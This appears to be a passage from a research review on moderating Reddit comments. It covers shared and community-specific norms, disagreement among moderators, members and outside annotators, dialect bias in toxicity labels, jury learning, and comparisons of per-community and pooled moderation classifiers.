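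| Meso | Flagged mainly within one cluster of subreddits | 21 | Jokes, personal anecdotes, comments that only say thanks |
| Micro | Flagged mainly by one subreddit's classifier | 15 | High-school-level science in r/askscience |

The other macro norms forbade misogynistic slurs, pornographic links, verbal attacks on Reddit or its communities, telling people they are too sensitive, and opposing political views about Donald Trump. The list does not seem to depend on the exact threshold, since *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* gives the same eight norms for a threshold of 85 classifiers.

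The norm about Trump is odd on this list because moderators removed different views depending on the subreddit, so this apparently universal norm consists of opposite local ones. The researchers' example is also full of insults, which may be what the classifiers recognised.

Forums in the same meso cluster remove similar kinds of comments but don't always cover similar subjects. The rival political forums r/The_Donald and r/hillaryclinton fell into the same cluster. Another cluster contained r/AskHistorians, r/science and r/ChangeMyView, where moderators removed jokes and comments that offered only a personal reaction. A cluster of mostly gaming forums had a norm against personal anecdotes.

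Hostility towards Muslims and immigrants appeared as a meso norm violation in a cluster of three subreddits: r/videos, r/gifs and r/OldSchoolCool. This doesn't show that the other 97 subreddits studied tolerated it. A classifier learns only from what people have posted and moderators have removed, so a community where nobody posts such comments will seem to have no norm against them.

Some micro norms were missing from the written rules. For example, moderators of r/AskReddit removed comments that cited Wikipedia, although no rule forbade it. In r/creepyPMs, a support forum, they removed comments that argued with or criticised the people posting. Far more of the norms the researchers identified lacked a matching written rule than had one.

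But the annotators may have misnamed some of these norms. They saw removed comments without the surrounding conversation, a limitation that *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021) also points out. They could not identify a norm for 32 of the 100 topics. They named one norm "excessive hedging", but their example is a comment suggesting that someone had misread another person's meaning, which moderators could equally have removed because it was part of a quarrel.

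The number of norms at each level is also a poor measure of how much communities share. Of the 44 norms, 36 are meso or micro, but the researchers looked for ten topics in each selection of comments, and they used one macro selection and ten selections for the clusters. They therefore had many more chances to find a local norm. They found no new norms when they looked for 20 topics instead, but the totals still depend on the number of clusters.

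### Different criteria for the same norm

Communities that share a norm may still disagree about what breaks it. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) looked for these differences in the same removal data, along with comments from October and November 2016 that were not removed.

The researchers trained a separate model for each subreddit. During training, the model split each comment into two pieces at random, scored each piece independently, and combined the scores to predict whether moderators had removed the whole comment. A model trained this way can also score a short expression by itself, from 0 to 1. The researchers collected common expressions of one to nine words from 60 subreddits and had each subreddit's model score all of them. Because moderators had removed half of the training comments, a score near 0.5 means the expression does little to predict whether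 moderators will remove a comment.

These scores capture much of what moderators respond to, but not all of it. Predicting removals by averaging the scores of three-word fragments gave an F1 of 0.69, while an ordinary classifier using the whole comment reached 0.81.

r/history and r/politics differed clearly on swearing. The expression "fucked up" scored 0.93 in r/history but 0.51 in r/politics, where it barely indicated removal.

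The researchers also grouped personal attacks by how their scores varied across subreddits. Direct insults such as "you are an idiot" averaged 0.84. Milder put-downs such as "you have no idea" averaged 0.56, and telling people what to do averaged 0.57. Among the six subreddits they compared, the strict ones were mostly strict about every kind of attack, but one had a much lower score for unrequested advice than expected from its other scores. Kim and colleagues think this is because direct guidance is normal in communities that exist to give advice. A model could not learn that exception from a general rule such as "be civil."

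Communities differed even more in how they treated talk about moderators. Scores for the word "mod" ranged from 0.18 to 0.99. To find out whether the models were reacting to criticism or to the word itself, the researchers had chatbots write 50 comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them. Of the 60 models, 16 flagged all 50. Those communities may discourage any discussion of moderation, or the models may have learned a shortcut, in which case they would remove polite questions to the moderators along with the abuse.

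A difference in scores does not always mean a difference in standards. "Russian" scored 0.96 in r/politics and 0.56 on average, because users there were accusing one another of being Russian spies. Moderators elsewhere might have removed the same accusation if anyone had made it. The method cannot separate what moderators tolerate from how each community uses a word.

### How much communities share

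The studies agree that most large English-language subreddits share a core of norms against insults, slurs, hate speech and spam. About three-quarters of active communities have written rules on respect and on low-quality content, and most of the macro norms concern abuse. Kim and colleagues, citing *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, also report that about 70% of violations are of widely recognised kinds, such as incivility, hate speech or spam. That figure comes from communities whose moderators explained their removals. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) found that models' accuracy differs substantially by type of rule, but a test that averages over all violations will mostly reflect accuracy on these common kinds.

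Outside the core, these communities differ mainly in what else they forbid. Few companies would ban jokes, thanks or personal anecdotes across a whole platform, but some moderators remove them every day. In such communities, a classifier that enforced only the platform's policy would err mostly by leaving up comments that moderators would remove. Even within the core, a comment that one community treats as ordinary bluntness can count as a personal attack in another.

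Communities that agree on a category such as incivility can still judge particular comments differently, so the 70% figure does not mean that a common standard could handle 70% of moderation decisions. The figure also leaves out comments that stay up, and many of the most important decisions are about those.

The sample also favours agreement on some points. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found removals in 41,097 subreddits but studied 100, which had 5.76 million subscribers on average. They excluded 18 communities that mostly used languages other than English. Their 100 did not include r/RoastMe, the most obvious exception to the macro norm against personal attacks. Smaller communities might have more unusual norms or simply fewer norms, but these data cannot show which.

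The removals date from around the 2016 US presidential election, so none were for using ChatGPT. The subreddit r/The_Donald supplied more of them than any other, but it no longer existed by 2025, so Kim and colleagues had to leave it out. A difference in dates between kept and removed posts can also distort a model's training. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which reused the removals, reports that the researchers had to rebuild their first matching set of kept posts after it failed an audit because of an "era leak". Kim and colleagues took their kept comments from two months and their removed ones from ten, so some of their scores may reflect when people wrote the comments.

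The 2018 data also do not distinguish AutoModerator's removals from human ones. If 50 subreddits copied the same list of banned words, classifiers trained on their removals would agree even if their moderators had different standards.

Some removals have nothing to do with what a person wrote. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) used keywords to sort the reasons for removing posts across hundreds of subreddits. It attributed 87,123 removals to the author having too little karma, 37,972 to the author not being verified and 24,266 to the account being new. Only 8,129 were for prohibited content. A model trained on such removals may learn to remove the same words no matter who writes them. These figures cover posts, whereas the studies of norms used comments, but the same problem arises wherever moderators screen authors this way.

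## Disagreement within communities: whose judgement a model learns

r/history and r/politics have different standards for swearing, but that doesn't mean that everyone in r/history shares one. A removal label records what a single moderator or bot did with a comment. If another moderator would have left the comment up, or if most members would have, a model trained on that label has learned one person's judgement and not the community's.

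### Moderators who overrule each other

Most moderation teams settle their disagreements in private, but some subreddits invite a bot that republishes their moderation log, which lists every approval and removal. *The Gray Area* used five years of these logs, up to November 2022, from 24 subreddits. They contain 4.3 million actions by 783 human moderators and 67 bots such as AutoModerator.

The researchers treated a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on it. By their count, 13.5% of cases were disputed. This is a share of logged actions, and each disputed comment has at least two logged actions, so the share of comments that were disputed may be lower.

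In most of the disputes, a human corrected a bot. A bot acted first and a human acted last in 87% of the disputed sequences, while only 8% began and ended with a human. Bots that acted first removed the comment 95% of the time, while humans who acted first approved it 69% of the time.

Keyword filters caused many of the bots' mistakes. AutoModerator removed one comment for the joking term "europoor", which was on a list of racist words, and a moderator restored it. Another filter, meant to catch a banned topic, matched the letters "tren" in "entrenched". But in some political subreddits, filters removed comments for words such as "idiot" even when people were describing themselves, and moderators rarely reversed these removals, so they look undisputed in the log.

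It is less clear how often human moderators disagreed with each other. *The Gray Area* also reports that 54% of the disputed material involved only human moderators. That is hard to reconcile with 8% of sequences, unless disputes among humans involved many more actions each than other disputes.

In the log's 11,587 pairs of opposite actions by two humans, the moderator who acted second, and whose decision therefore prevailed, had served 51 days longer on average. The researchers interpret this as experienced moderators correcting less experienced ones. It could also reflect rank, since newcomers may hesitate to overrule senior colleagues whatever the merits. A dataset that treats the last action as correct, as *The Gray Area* does, therefore slightly favours senior moderators' views.

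Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments came with a usable reason. Among these, some violations were disputed more often than others. Trolling accounted for nearly 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, in which users of one subreddit disrupt another, also made up a larger share of disputed cases than of undisputed ones, while spam, links and formatting made up a smaller share. A moderator can check a comment's format by looking at it, whereas recognising a troll means guessing what someone intended. Even moderators on the same team can disagree about which comments count as harassment or hate speech.

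### How well models predict disputed decisions

*The Gray Area* then tested six language models on 1,000 cases from each subreddit, half of them disputed. Each half contained 250 comments that moderators ultimately removed and 250 that they approved. It scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for removals and approvals. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5, since the two outcomes were equally common.

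| Type of case | Llama 70B | Gemini Flash | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed, humans only | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Disputed, with a bot involved | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Disputed among humans | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Undisputed, with a bot involved | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The models did almost as well when a human had corrected a bot as when humans had raised no dispute. They did badly on undisputed bot actions, perhaps because bots often act on a keyword or the age of an account rather than what a comment means.

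The low scores for disputes among human moderators are harder to interpret because one moderator had approved each comment and another had removed it, so either answer from the model matched a decision by someone on the team. The researchers marked the answer right only if it matched the last decision. Even the best score, 0.61 on undisputed human decisions, is poor, but the models were small or have since been surpassed, and they were given each comment without the surrounding conversation.

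The researchers also measured how much a comment's text helps predict moderators' final decision. They trained a smaller classifier on the comments and compared the probability it gave to that decision based on the text (*p*) with the probability based only on how common the decision was (*q*). The measure, pointwise V-information, is log₂ *p* − log₂ *q*. If moderators remove half of all comments, and the classifier gives an 80% chance of removal to one they removed, the score is log₂ 0.8 − log₂ 0.5, or 0.68. A negative score means that the text lowered the probability the classifier gave to the actual decision. One removed comment, in which someone was pleased to be "on our way back up" and was buying more, scored −2.41 because the classifier had given it only about a 9% chance of removal.

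Disputes among humans scored lower on this measure than undisputed human decisions. *The Gray Area* concludes that such cases are inherently hard and that more capable models may not be enough. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that the comment alone did not give this classifier enough information. Moderators can also see the conversation and the commenter's history, and a model with the same information might do better.

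In disputed cases, the subreddit mattered about as much as the clarity of the comment's text in predicting whether Llama 70B would match a human moderator's action. The researchers used a regression to estimate the chance of a match, which was about 53% in the baseline case. It fell to 46% in a subreddit one standard deviation harder to predict than average and rose to 60% in one that was one standard deviation easier. Going from unclear to clear text, also a difference of two standard deviations, raised the chance from about 47% to 59%. The model was therefore noticeably better at guessing some teams' decisions than others', even for comments of similar clarity and topic. Local norms are one explanation, but the subreddit effect also includes any other differences between communities, such as how precisely they write their rules.

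All 24 communities chose to publish their logs, and most, like r/conspiracy and r/socialism, discuss politics or other contentious subjects. Their moderators may disagree with each other more than those of a knitting forum, or may be more careful because outsiders can check their work.

### Members and their moderators

Moderators who agree with each other on every comment could still disagree with the people they moderate. Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) tested for such a gap in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*. They approached the moderators of 20 large subreddits, and only those of r/ChangeMyView agreed to share the private records the study needed. The researchers collected 441,000 comments posted there over three months in 2021, along with users' reports and moderators' decisions. In spring 2022 they surveyed 798 people in the United States who had commented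 in the forum.

Each person saw five comments reported for breaking a rule, each shown with its post and any comment it replied to. They said what they would do as a moderator and what they thought the actual moderators would do. The survey showed them the forum's five rules only after this, and asked how strongly they supported each one. They then went through the comments again and marked which rules each one broke. Altogether they rated 1,876 comments.

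Members supported the rules, and four of the five rules averaged more than 4 out of 5 for support. Members were much less likely to agree with how moderators applied them. The correlation between members' opinions and moderators' decisions ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45, depending on the rule, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The correlation was lowest for Rule 1, which requires direct replies to challenge some part of the poster's view. Members predicted that moderators would remove 39% of the comments reported under this rule, but moderators had removed 80%.

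Members didn't agree with one another either. Two people rated each comment, and they disagreed about 30% of the time. Under Rule 2, which bans rudeness, 87 pairs split over whether to remove a comment, 65 agreed not to remove it and 54 agreed to remove it. If a designer distrusted the moderators and trained a model on members' judgements instead, the model would remove fewer comments but still go against many members.

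Koshy and colleagues gave a similar task to four of the forum's 19 moderators. Two moderators judged each of 134 comments. They disagreed with each other on 14% of the comments, half the rate of members who rated the same ones. But they disagreed with the original decision on 26%, not much lower than the members' 30%. The test was small, and the researchers had deliberately included awkward cases. If the result held more widely, another moderator on the same team would reject about a quarter of the removal labels for such comments. A model could then be marked wrong many times for errors that an experienced moderator would also have made.

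In the last part of the survey, members read the rules and then marked many more comments as violations, at a rate closer to the moderators' own. But their choices matched the moderators' decisions only slightly better, and the improvement was not statistically significant. A language model given the rules could likewise become stricter without getting much better at identifying the comments moderators would judge to be violations.

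The moderators may not be to blame for all of this. The survey used reported comments, which are more contentious than most, and participants may have answered on instinct. The moderators may also be stricter than members on purpose. Rule 3, which forbids accusing others of arguing in bad faith, had the least support, averaging 3.5. One moderator told the researchers that the rule "was adopted precisely because so many users disagreed" that such accusations were rude. A forum for changing people's minds may need such a rule even if many of its members would not have chosen it.

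The choice of members would affect the answer too. People who commented often in r/ChangeMyView supported its rules more than others, while people with more removed comments supported them less. The survey probably missed people who had already left because of the moderation, so it may overstate how much the community agrees with its moderators.

### Outside annotators and the people concerned

A platform-wide classifier usually learns from annotators, people paid by a company or research team to label posts. They may know nothing about the group whose language they are judging, which can bias their labels. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used a program to estimate which tweets in two widely used collections were in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans. In both collections, the crowdworkers who labelled the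 tweets were more likely to label those in this dialect as offensive or abusive.

A classifier trained on the first collection then exaggerated the pattern. Among tweets that the annotators had considered inoffensive, it flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in the dialect the researchers call White-aligned English. Its overall accuracy did not reveal this, because it was higher for African American English (94.3%) than for White-aligned English (87.5%). Accuracy was higher because annotators had labelled the great majority of the African American English tweets offensive, so the classifier usually matched their labels when it flagged one. The collection's creators had searched for tweets using a list of hate-speech terms, so the exact rates do not describe ordinary conversation. But Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and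 Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on five sets of Twitter data.

Some of the flagged words are slurs, such as "queer", that the people they once targeted have reclaimed, and others are just informal. Perspective, a toxicity-scoring tool from Google's parent company, scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although speakers of African American English understand both as harmless.

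A majority vote among general annotators can produce such errors. Suppose one annotator in five knows that a word is friendly in a certain dialect, and the other four always take it as an insult. If a company picks five annotators at random for each post containing the word and follows the majority, it will label only about 6% of those posts friendly. The other 94% will enter the training data as offensive. A classifier trained on these labels will associate the word with offence, and a platform that applies it everywhere will wrongly flag people who use the word among themselves. Hiring more annotators from the same pool makes the problem worse, because a larger panel is even more likely to have a majority that takes the word as an insult.

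Telling annotators more about a post can help them judge it. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether anyone could find each tweet offensive, and told some of them its likely dialect. On a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes), the average answer for African American English tweets was 0.55 without this information and 0.44 with it. Most of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid appearing prejudiced.

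Annotators' beliefs affect their ratings, as does their knowledge. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their views. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A vote among annotators with these beliefs could therefore let abuse of Black users through and wrongly flag Black users' own speech.

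More recently, *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected about 40,000 toxicity ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and LGBTQ+ people. Three of each post's six ratings came from members of the targeted group and three from outsiders. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than insiders to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people. Relying on outsiders can therefore lead to removing too many posts about some groups and leaving up posts about others that the people concerned find harmful.

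Existing moderation tools matched the insiders' judgements poorly. OpenAI's moderation tool agreed with them on 63.6% of test posts and Perspective on 58.6%. The researchers then trained copies of the same language model on different labels and tested them all against insiders' judgements. Agreement was 72.3% for the copy trained on outsiders' labels, 74.9% for the one trained on a majority vote of everyone, and 75.2% for the one trained on insiders' labels. The last two differ by about two posts in a test set of 669. Adding insiders to the vote therefore improved agreement almost as much as using only insiders' labels, at least when insiders made up half of the voters.

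These results come from posts written by one language model and conversations written around them by another, and all the annotators lived in the United States. An identity group also differs from a community like r/ChangeMyView, which has its own space and rules. A per-community model might do better on reclaimed words if it learned from moderators who used them, but a forum's moderators do not always share its members' backgrounds. Suvarna and colleagues also warn that a single score for any group hides the range of opinion within it.

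### Jury learning

Averaging annotators' answers settles disagreements without anyone deciding whose view should prevail. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that makes this choice explicit. The researchers used 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. The 17,280 annotators had also given details such as their race, gender and politics. When the researchers reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, annotators disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

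The method first trains a model to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. The model uses the comment's text, the annotator's past ratings and the groups the annotator belongs to. Whoever runs the system then sets the makeup of a jury of, say, twelve people by reserving seats for annotators with certain characteristics. The system fills the seats at random with annotators who fit, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this process 100 times and takes the median rating as the verdict, so that one unusual jury does not determine the result.

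The podcast insult from r/RoastMe shows how the composition can change the verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an average rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, and that the model predicts an average of 0.4 from r/RoastMe regulars and 1.6 from other Reddit users.

| Jury | Average predicted rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2 regulars, 10 others | (2 × 0.4 + 10 × 1.6) ÷ 12 = 1.4 | Toxic |
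| 6 regulars, 6 others | (6 × 0.4 + 6 × 1.6) ÷ 12 = 1.0 | Toxic |
| 7 regulars, 5 others | (7 × 0.4 + 5 × 1.6) ÷ 12 = 0.9 | Not toxic |

Gordon and colleagues include a tool that searches for the smallest change of seats that would flip a jury's verdict. For the first jury in the table, five seats would have to change. The evenly divided jury reverses its decision if one more seat goes to a regular. When changing one seat is enough, a moderator knows that the verdict depends heavily on who is judging.

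Jury learning predicted individual annotators' ratings better than an ordinary classifier did, though far from perfectly. On the five-point scale, the ordinary classifier was wrong by 0.90 points on average, and by 1.12 points for Black annotators. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.61 and 0.65. A version that used annotators' groups but not their identities had an overall error of 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowing the individual, which is a reason to be wary of assuming that any demographic group shares a single view.

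In a separate study, the researchers asked 18 moderators, most of them from Discord, to design juries for an imaginary platform. An ordinary classifier's jury is, in effect, the people who labelled its training data, and in this dataset 74% of them were white. The 16 moderators whose juries the researchers could analyse gave non-white people 2.9 times as much representation as they had among the labellers. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that divided the annotators. Some of the reversals may have come from the change of method rather than the change of jury, because the ordinary classifier was a different model.

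The jurors are also simulated, so they don't discuss a case or hear from its author, as a real jury of users might. This dataset's annotators rated how toxic a comment was, not whether it broke a particular community's rule. Using this method to judge rudeness in r/ChangeMyView would require ratings from people who knew how the forum applies Rule 2, along with enough personal information about them to assign them to jury seats. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that this information could be sensitive and might leak.

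Their method does not settle who should pick the jury. They imagine the founder of a news-sharing site inviting members to try out different juries and agree on one, but an owner could just as easily use the software to exclude a group. They recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries, and warn that a platform could use the method to avoid taking a position and to escape blame for the results. In r/RoastMe, somebody would still have to decide how many seats to give regulars, people who had posted their own photographs, and users who had never visited the forum.

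## Training experiments: one model per community, one for all, or one per type of violation

A platform can train one model on every community's decisions, a separate model for each community, or a separate model for each type of violation, such as incivility or spam. A single model that cannot tell communities apart must make some errors, however much data it has.

### The error a single standard must make

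Suppose two communities see the same mix of comments, and their moderators would disagree about a share *d* of them. A model that applies one standard to both will be wrong about each disputed comment in one community or the other. If the smaller community has a share *w* of the traffic, the model makes the fewest errors by always applying the larger community's standard. It is then wrong on *w* × *d* of all comments, and all of these errors fall on the smaller community, where the error rate is *d*.

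The table shows what happens to 1,000 comments if *w* is 20% and *d* is 10%.

| What the model does with disputed comments | Errors in the larger community (800 comments) | Errors in the smaller community (200 comments) | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the larger community | 0 | 20 (10%) | 2% |
| Follows the smaller community | 80 (10%) | 0 | 8% |
| Follows each on half of them | 40 (5%) | 10 (5%) | 5% |

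Training normally minimises total error, so it pushes a pooled model towards the first row. A company that published only the 2% figure would hide the 10% error rate in the smaller community.

In practice, 10% is a high value for *d*. Kim and colleagues note that moderators typically remove about 5% of Reddit comments. Two communities that each remove 5% can disagree about at most 10%, and only if they never remove the same comment. But a smaller *d* can also matter. Suppose *d* is 2%, the smaller community removes 5% of comments, and it would remove all the disputed ones. A model that follows the larger community will then miss 40% of the smaller one's violations.

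The calculation assumes that the model can't tell which community a comment comes from, but the text often reveals this even without the community's name. In *MoMoE*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to guess which of seven subreddits a comment came from, using only the comment and the one before it, and it was right 78% of the time. A remark about an anime series is easy to place, but the podcast insult could come from almost anywhere.

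### Too few removals to learn from

A per-community model avoids this error but makes others, because it has fewer examples to learn from. If a pooled model followed the larger community perfectly, the smaller one would do better with its own model only if that model misjudged fewer than 10% of comments. A real pooled model will misjudge some share *p* of comments by the larger community's standard. If *p* is less than *d*, its error rate in the smaller community lies between *d* − *p* and *d* + *p*, because its mistakes match the smaller community's standard where the two communities disagree and add errors where they agree.

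Few communities have enough removals to train a good model. The published totals for the ten months of data used in *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* imply that subreddits outside the top 100 averaged at most about 15 removals each.

In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) trained each community's model on 4,000 removed comments and 4,000 that stayed up. A subreddit with 15 removals every ten months would need more than 200 years to collect 4,000 removed comments. Computing power is much less of an obstacle, since Kim and colleagues could train a model for one subreddit in under two hours on a single graphics processor.

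### Separate models for 15 subreddits

Zhan and colleagues worked with 15 popular subreddits that had enough data. They took 10,000 comments from each, half of them removed by moderators, and set aside a fifth for testing. They trained three small, openly available language models on each subreddit separately, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. They compared these with larger commercial models that had no such training. Every model received the comment, the one before it and the subreddit's rules.

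| Model | Average accuracy | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo, trained per subreddit | 77.9% | 0.776 | 0.777 |
| GPT-4o, rules only | 65.8% | 0.763 | 0.447 |
| Command R+, rules only | 60.5% | 0.855 | 0.228 |

The other two small models averaged 77.2% and 72.5%. Zhan and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the large models wrongly flag fewer comments but miss more violations. This is clearest for Command R+, which was usually right when it flagged a comment but found fewer than a quarter of the removed comments. GPT-4o had much lower recall than Mistral NeMo and no higher average precision.

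The benefit of local training varied a great deal from one subreddit to another.

| Subreddit | Mistral NeMo, trained on that subreddit | GPT-4o, rules only |
|---|---|---|
| r/ChangeMyView | 91.6% | 76.6% |
| r/movies | 83.2% | 79.8% |
| r/politics | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| r/askscience | 74.5% | 54.1% |
| r/anime | 74.3% | 52.9% |
| r/AskReddit | 64.9% | 60.2% |

GPT-4o found 66% of the removals in r/movies but only 13% in r/askscience, where moderators also remove comments that are polite but scientifically too basic. Local training probably helped most where moderators enforced standards that a general model would not predict.

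A subreddit with more removed comments does not necessarily get a more accurate model. r/AskReddit had about 110,000 removed comments in the full data, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, but its model was the least accurate of the 15 that Zhan and colleagues trained. They used the same number of comments for every subreddit, so r/AskReddit's model might have improved with more. Discussions on r/AskReddit also cover almost any subject, which may make removals harder to predict from the text.

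The comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-4o. The removals date from 2016 and 2017, but the researchers requested the rules from Reddit years later, so some of the rules may have been added after the removals. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model that newer ones have far surpassed, so its scores are a poor guide to what a general model can do now. Adding two or four randomly chosen examples to its instructions made little difference.

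When a community rents a model from a company, an update can change how strictly the model moderates. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, average recall fell from 0.557 to 0.447, and the later version missed 2,166 comments that the earlier one had correctly flagged. A moderation team using GPT-4o would have become more lenient that summer without changing any of its rules. A community that runs its own copy of an open model can decide when to update it.

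### Per-community and pooled models compared

*SLM-Mod* did not test a single model trained on all communities together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from learning local standards. Training on any Reddit removals might have produced part of it.

Kim and colleagues tested both designs on comment removals and reported F1 and AUC. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen removed comment higher than a randomly chosen one that stayed up, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate models for each subreddit averaged an F1 of 0.81 and an AUC of 0.90. A single model trained on 60 subreddits together, without their names, averaged an F1 of 0.73 and an AUC of 0.80.

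The models had unequal training data, because the researchers tested them on 97 subreddits and at least 37 of those subreddits had contributed nothing to the pooled model. Some of the gap therefore comes from the pooled model's unfamiliarity with those communities rather than from blending different standards.

Local models can also learn misleading patterns from local data. In r/fantasyfootball, the phrase "should I use" strongly predicted removal, probably because a rule bans threads about a user's own team. But the same question is allowed in the right thread, and the model had no data on which thread a comment came from. In r/Games, the names of some game companies predicted removal because moderators had often removed criticism of them. A model trained on those decisions might also remove fair criticism, whether or not the moderators would want it to.

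The closest comparison on equal data uses upvotes instead of removals. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected up to 5,000 comments from each of 15 subreddits. They trained models to distinguish comments scoring in their subreddit's top 5% from those in the bottom 70%. The pooled and per-community models used the same total data, so each pooled model learned from about 15 times as many comments as a per-community one.

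| Type of model | Pooled AUC | Average per-community AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| BERT, an early language model | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, a newer version | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The local models did better every time, but for the two language models the lead was only 0.01, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.04 or 0.05 in the local models' scores across communities. Perhaps a more capable pooled model can better identify which community a text comes from. ModernBERT's pooled version also beat BERT's local versions, so a better model helped more than separate training did.

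An average can also hide large differences between communities. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025) used features of posts' language to predict which ones would score highly in 100 subreddits. The local models, each trained on one subreddit, had an average AUC of 0.726, and the pooled model, trained on all of them, had an AUC of 0.654. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the researchers calculated the pooled figure on posts from all the subreddits mixed together.

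Their results for individual subreddits are more useful. In the ten that gained most from a local model, including r/DnD and r/nosleep, AUC rose by 0.10 to 0.23. In the ten that lost most, including r/selfie and r/PrequelMemes, it fell by 0.10 to 0.17. To see why, Goyal and colleagues measured how far the average language of each subreddit was from that of all 100 together. The distance was about 50% greater for the subreddits that gained than for those that lost. This suggests that communities with distinctive language benefit from their own models, while others do better with a model trained on the pooled data. But the test used only those 20 extreme cases, and some of the subreddits that lost consist mainly of images, which the models could not process.

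Upvotes come from readers and removals from moderators, so a community with unusual upvoting patterns can still remove the same kinds of content as other communities. None of these three studies compared the designs on removals with equal data and a pooled model that was given the community as an input. Without that test, it is hard to know how much a community loses by relying on a pooled model.

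### Borrowing other communities' models

A new community with no removals of its own can use classifiers trained on communities that have many. An early example was *Crossmod*, a system to assist Reddit's moderators that Chandrasekharan, Gandhi and colleagues published in 2019. It uses the 100 subreddit classifiers that the same group had used to find macro norms, and counts each one's prediction as a vote on whether to remove a comment.

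Voting works badly for unusual norms. A rule that only one community enforces gets about one vote in 100, so the system will miss almost every violation. In r/RoastMe, the votes would count against many insults people had asked for. The classifiers were also crude by current standards, since each represented a comment as an average of its words and short phrases.

Zhan and colleagues tested borrowing more directly by using one subreddit's model in another. They discuss three subreddits in detail. In the table, the first two columns of scores are for Mistral NeMo, and the third averages the scores of borrowed models.

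| Subreddit | Its own model | Best borrowed model | Average borrowed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/movies | 83% | 80%, from r/aww or r/nba | 69% |
| r/IAmA | 79% | 75%, from r/politics | 64% |
| r/askscience | 75% | 65%, from r/science or r/history | 58% |

The best model trained on another subreddit came close to the local model's performance in r/movies but was well below it in r/askscience. r/AskReddit was an exception, since for each of the three small models, at least seven other subreddits' versions did better there than r/AskReddit's own.

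A new community would not know which model to borrow, because finding the best one requires the removal records it lacks. Zhan and colleagues tested whether the subreddits' relative sizes, descriptions and rules could help identify a suitable model. Only four of 135 tests showed a statistically significant relationship in the expected direction, fewer than the roughly seven expected by chance. The best source for r/IAmA, a forum where people answer questions about their lives, was r/politics, which is not an obvious match.

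*MoMoE* tries to solve this problem by choosing a different mix of models for each comment. Goyal and colleagues call these models "experts". One version has seven community experts, each trained on a single subreddit, such as r/AskHistorians, r/politics or r/ChangeMyView. The system works in three main steps:

1. **Allocate.** The system gives each expert a weight according to how closely the comment resembles those in the expert's training data. It can use a classifier or a measure of similarity in meaning.
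2. **Predict.** The experts with the highest weights each decide whether to remove the comment.
3. **Aggregate.** The system combines their decisions, either by adding up the weights of those in favour of removal or by counting each expert equally.

Whether the last step weights the experts' votes or counts them equally can change the result. Suppose the r/AskReddit expert has a weight of 0.6 and would keep a comment, while the r/politics and r/ChangeMyView experts have weights of 0.25 and 0.15 and would remove it. The weights for removal add up to 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the comment stays. A simple majority vote would remove it, two to one.

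After the decision, GPT-4o writes a short explanation for moderators. In a check of 120 explanations, all matched what the experts had decided. This agreement makes the system easier to inspect, but it doesn't show that the decisions were right.

Goyal and colleagues tested the system on 30 subreddits that were not in its training data. Half of the test comments had been removed. The pooled model in the table was trained on the same seven subreddits as the community experts.

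| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Community experts, best version | 0.72 |
| Violation-type experts, best version | 0.67 |
| Pooled model, best version | 0.656 |
| GPT-4o | 0.521 |
| Detoxify, a toxicity classifier | 0.38 |
| Flagging every comment | 0.67 |

The last row is a calculation, not a result from the study. On a test set that is half removals, a system that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and so an F1 of 0.67. F1 therefore favours systems that flag many comments. GPT-4o flagged few, with a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.38. One version of the community experts, based on the small model Llama, had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.73. Those averages imply that both were about 65% accurate, so the gap in F1 comes largely from how readily each system flags comments.

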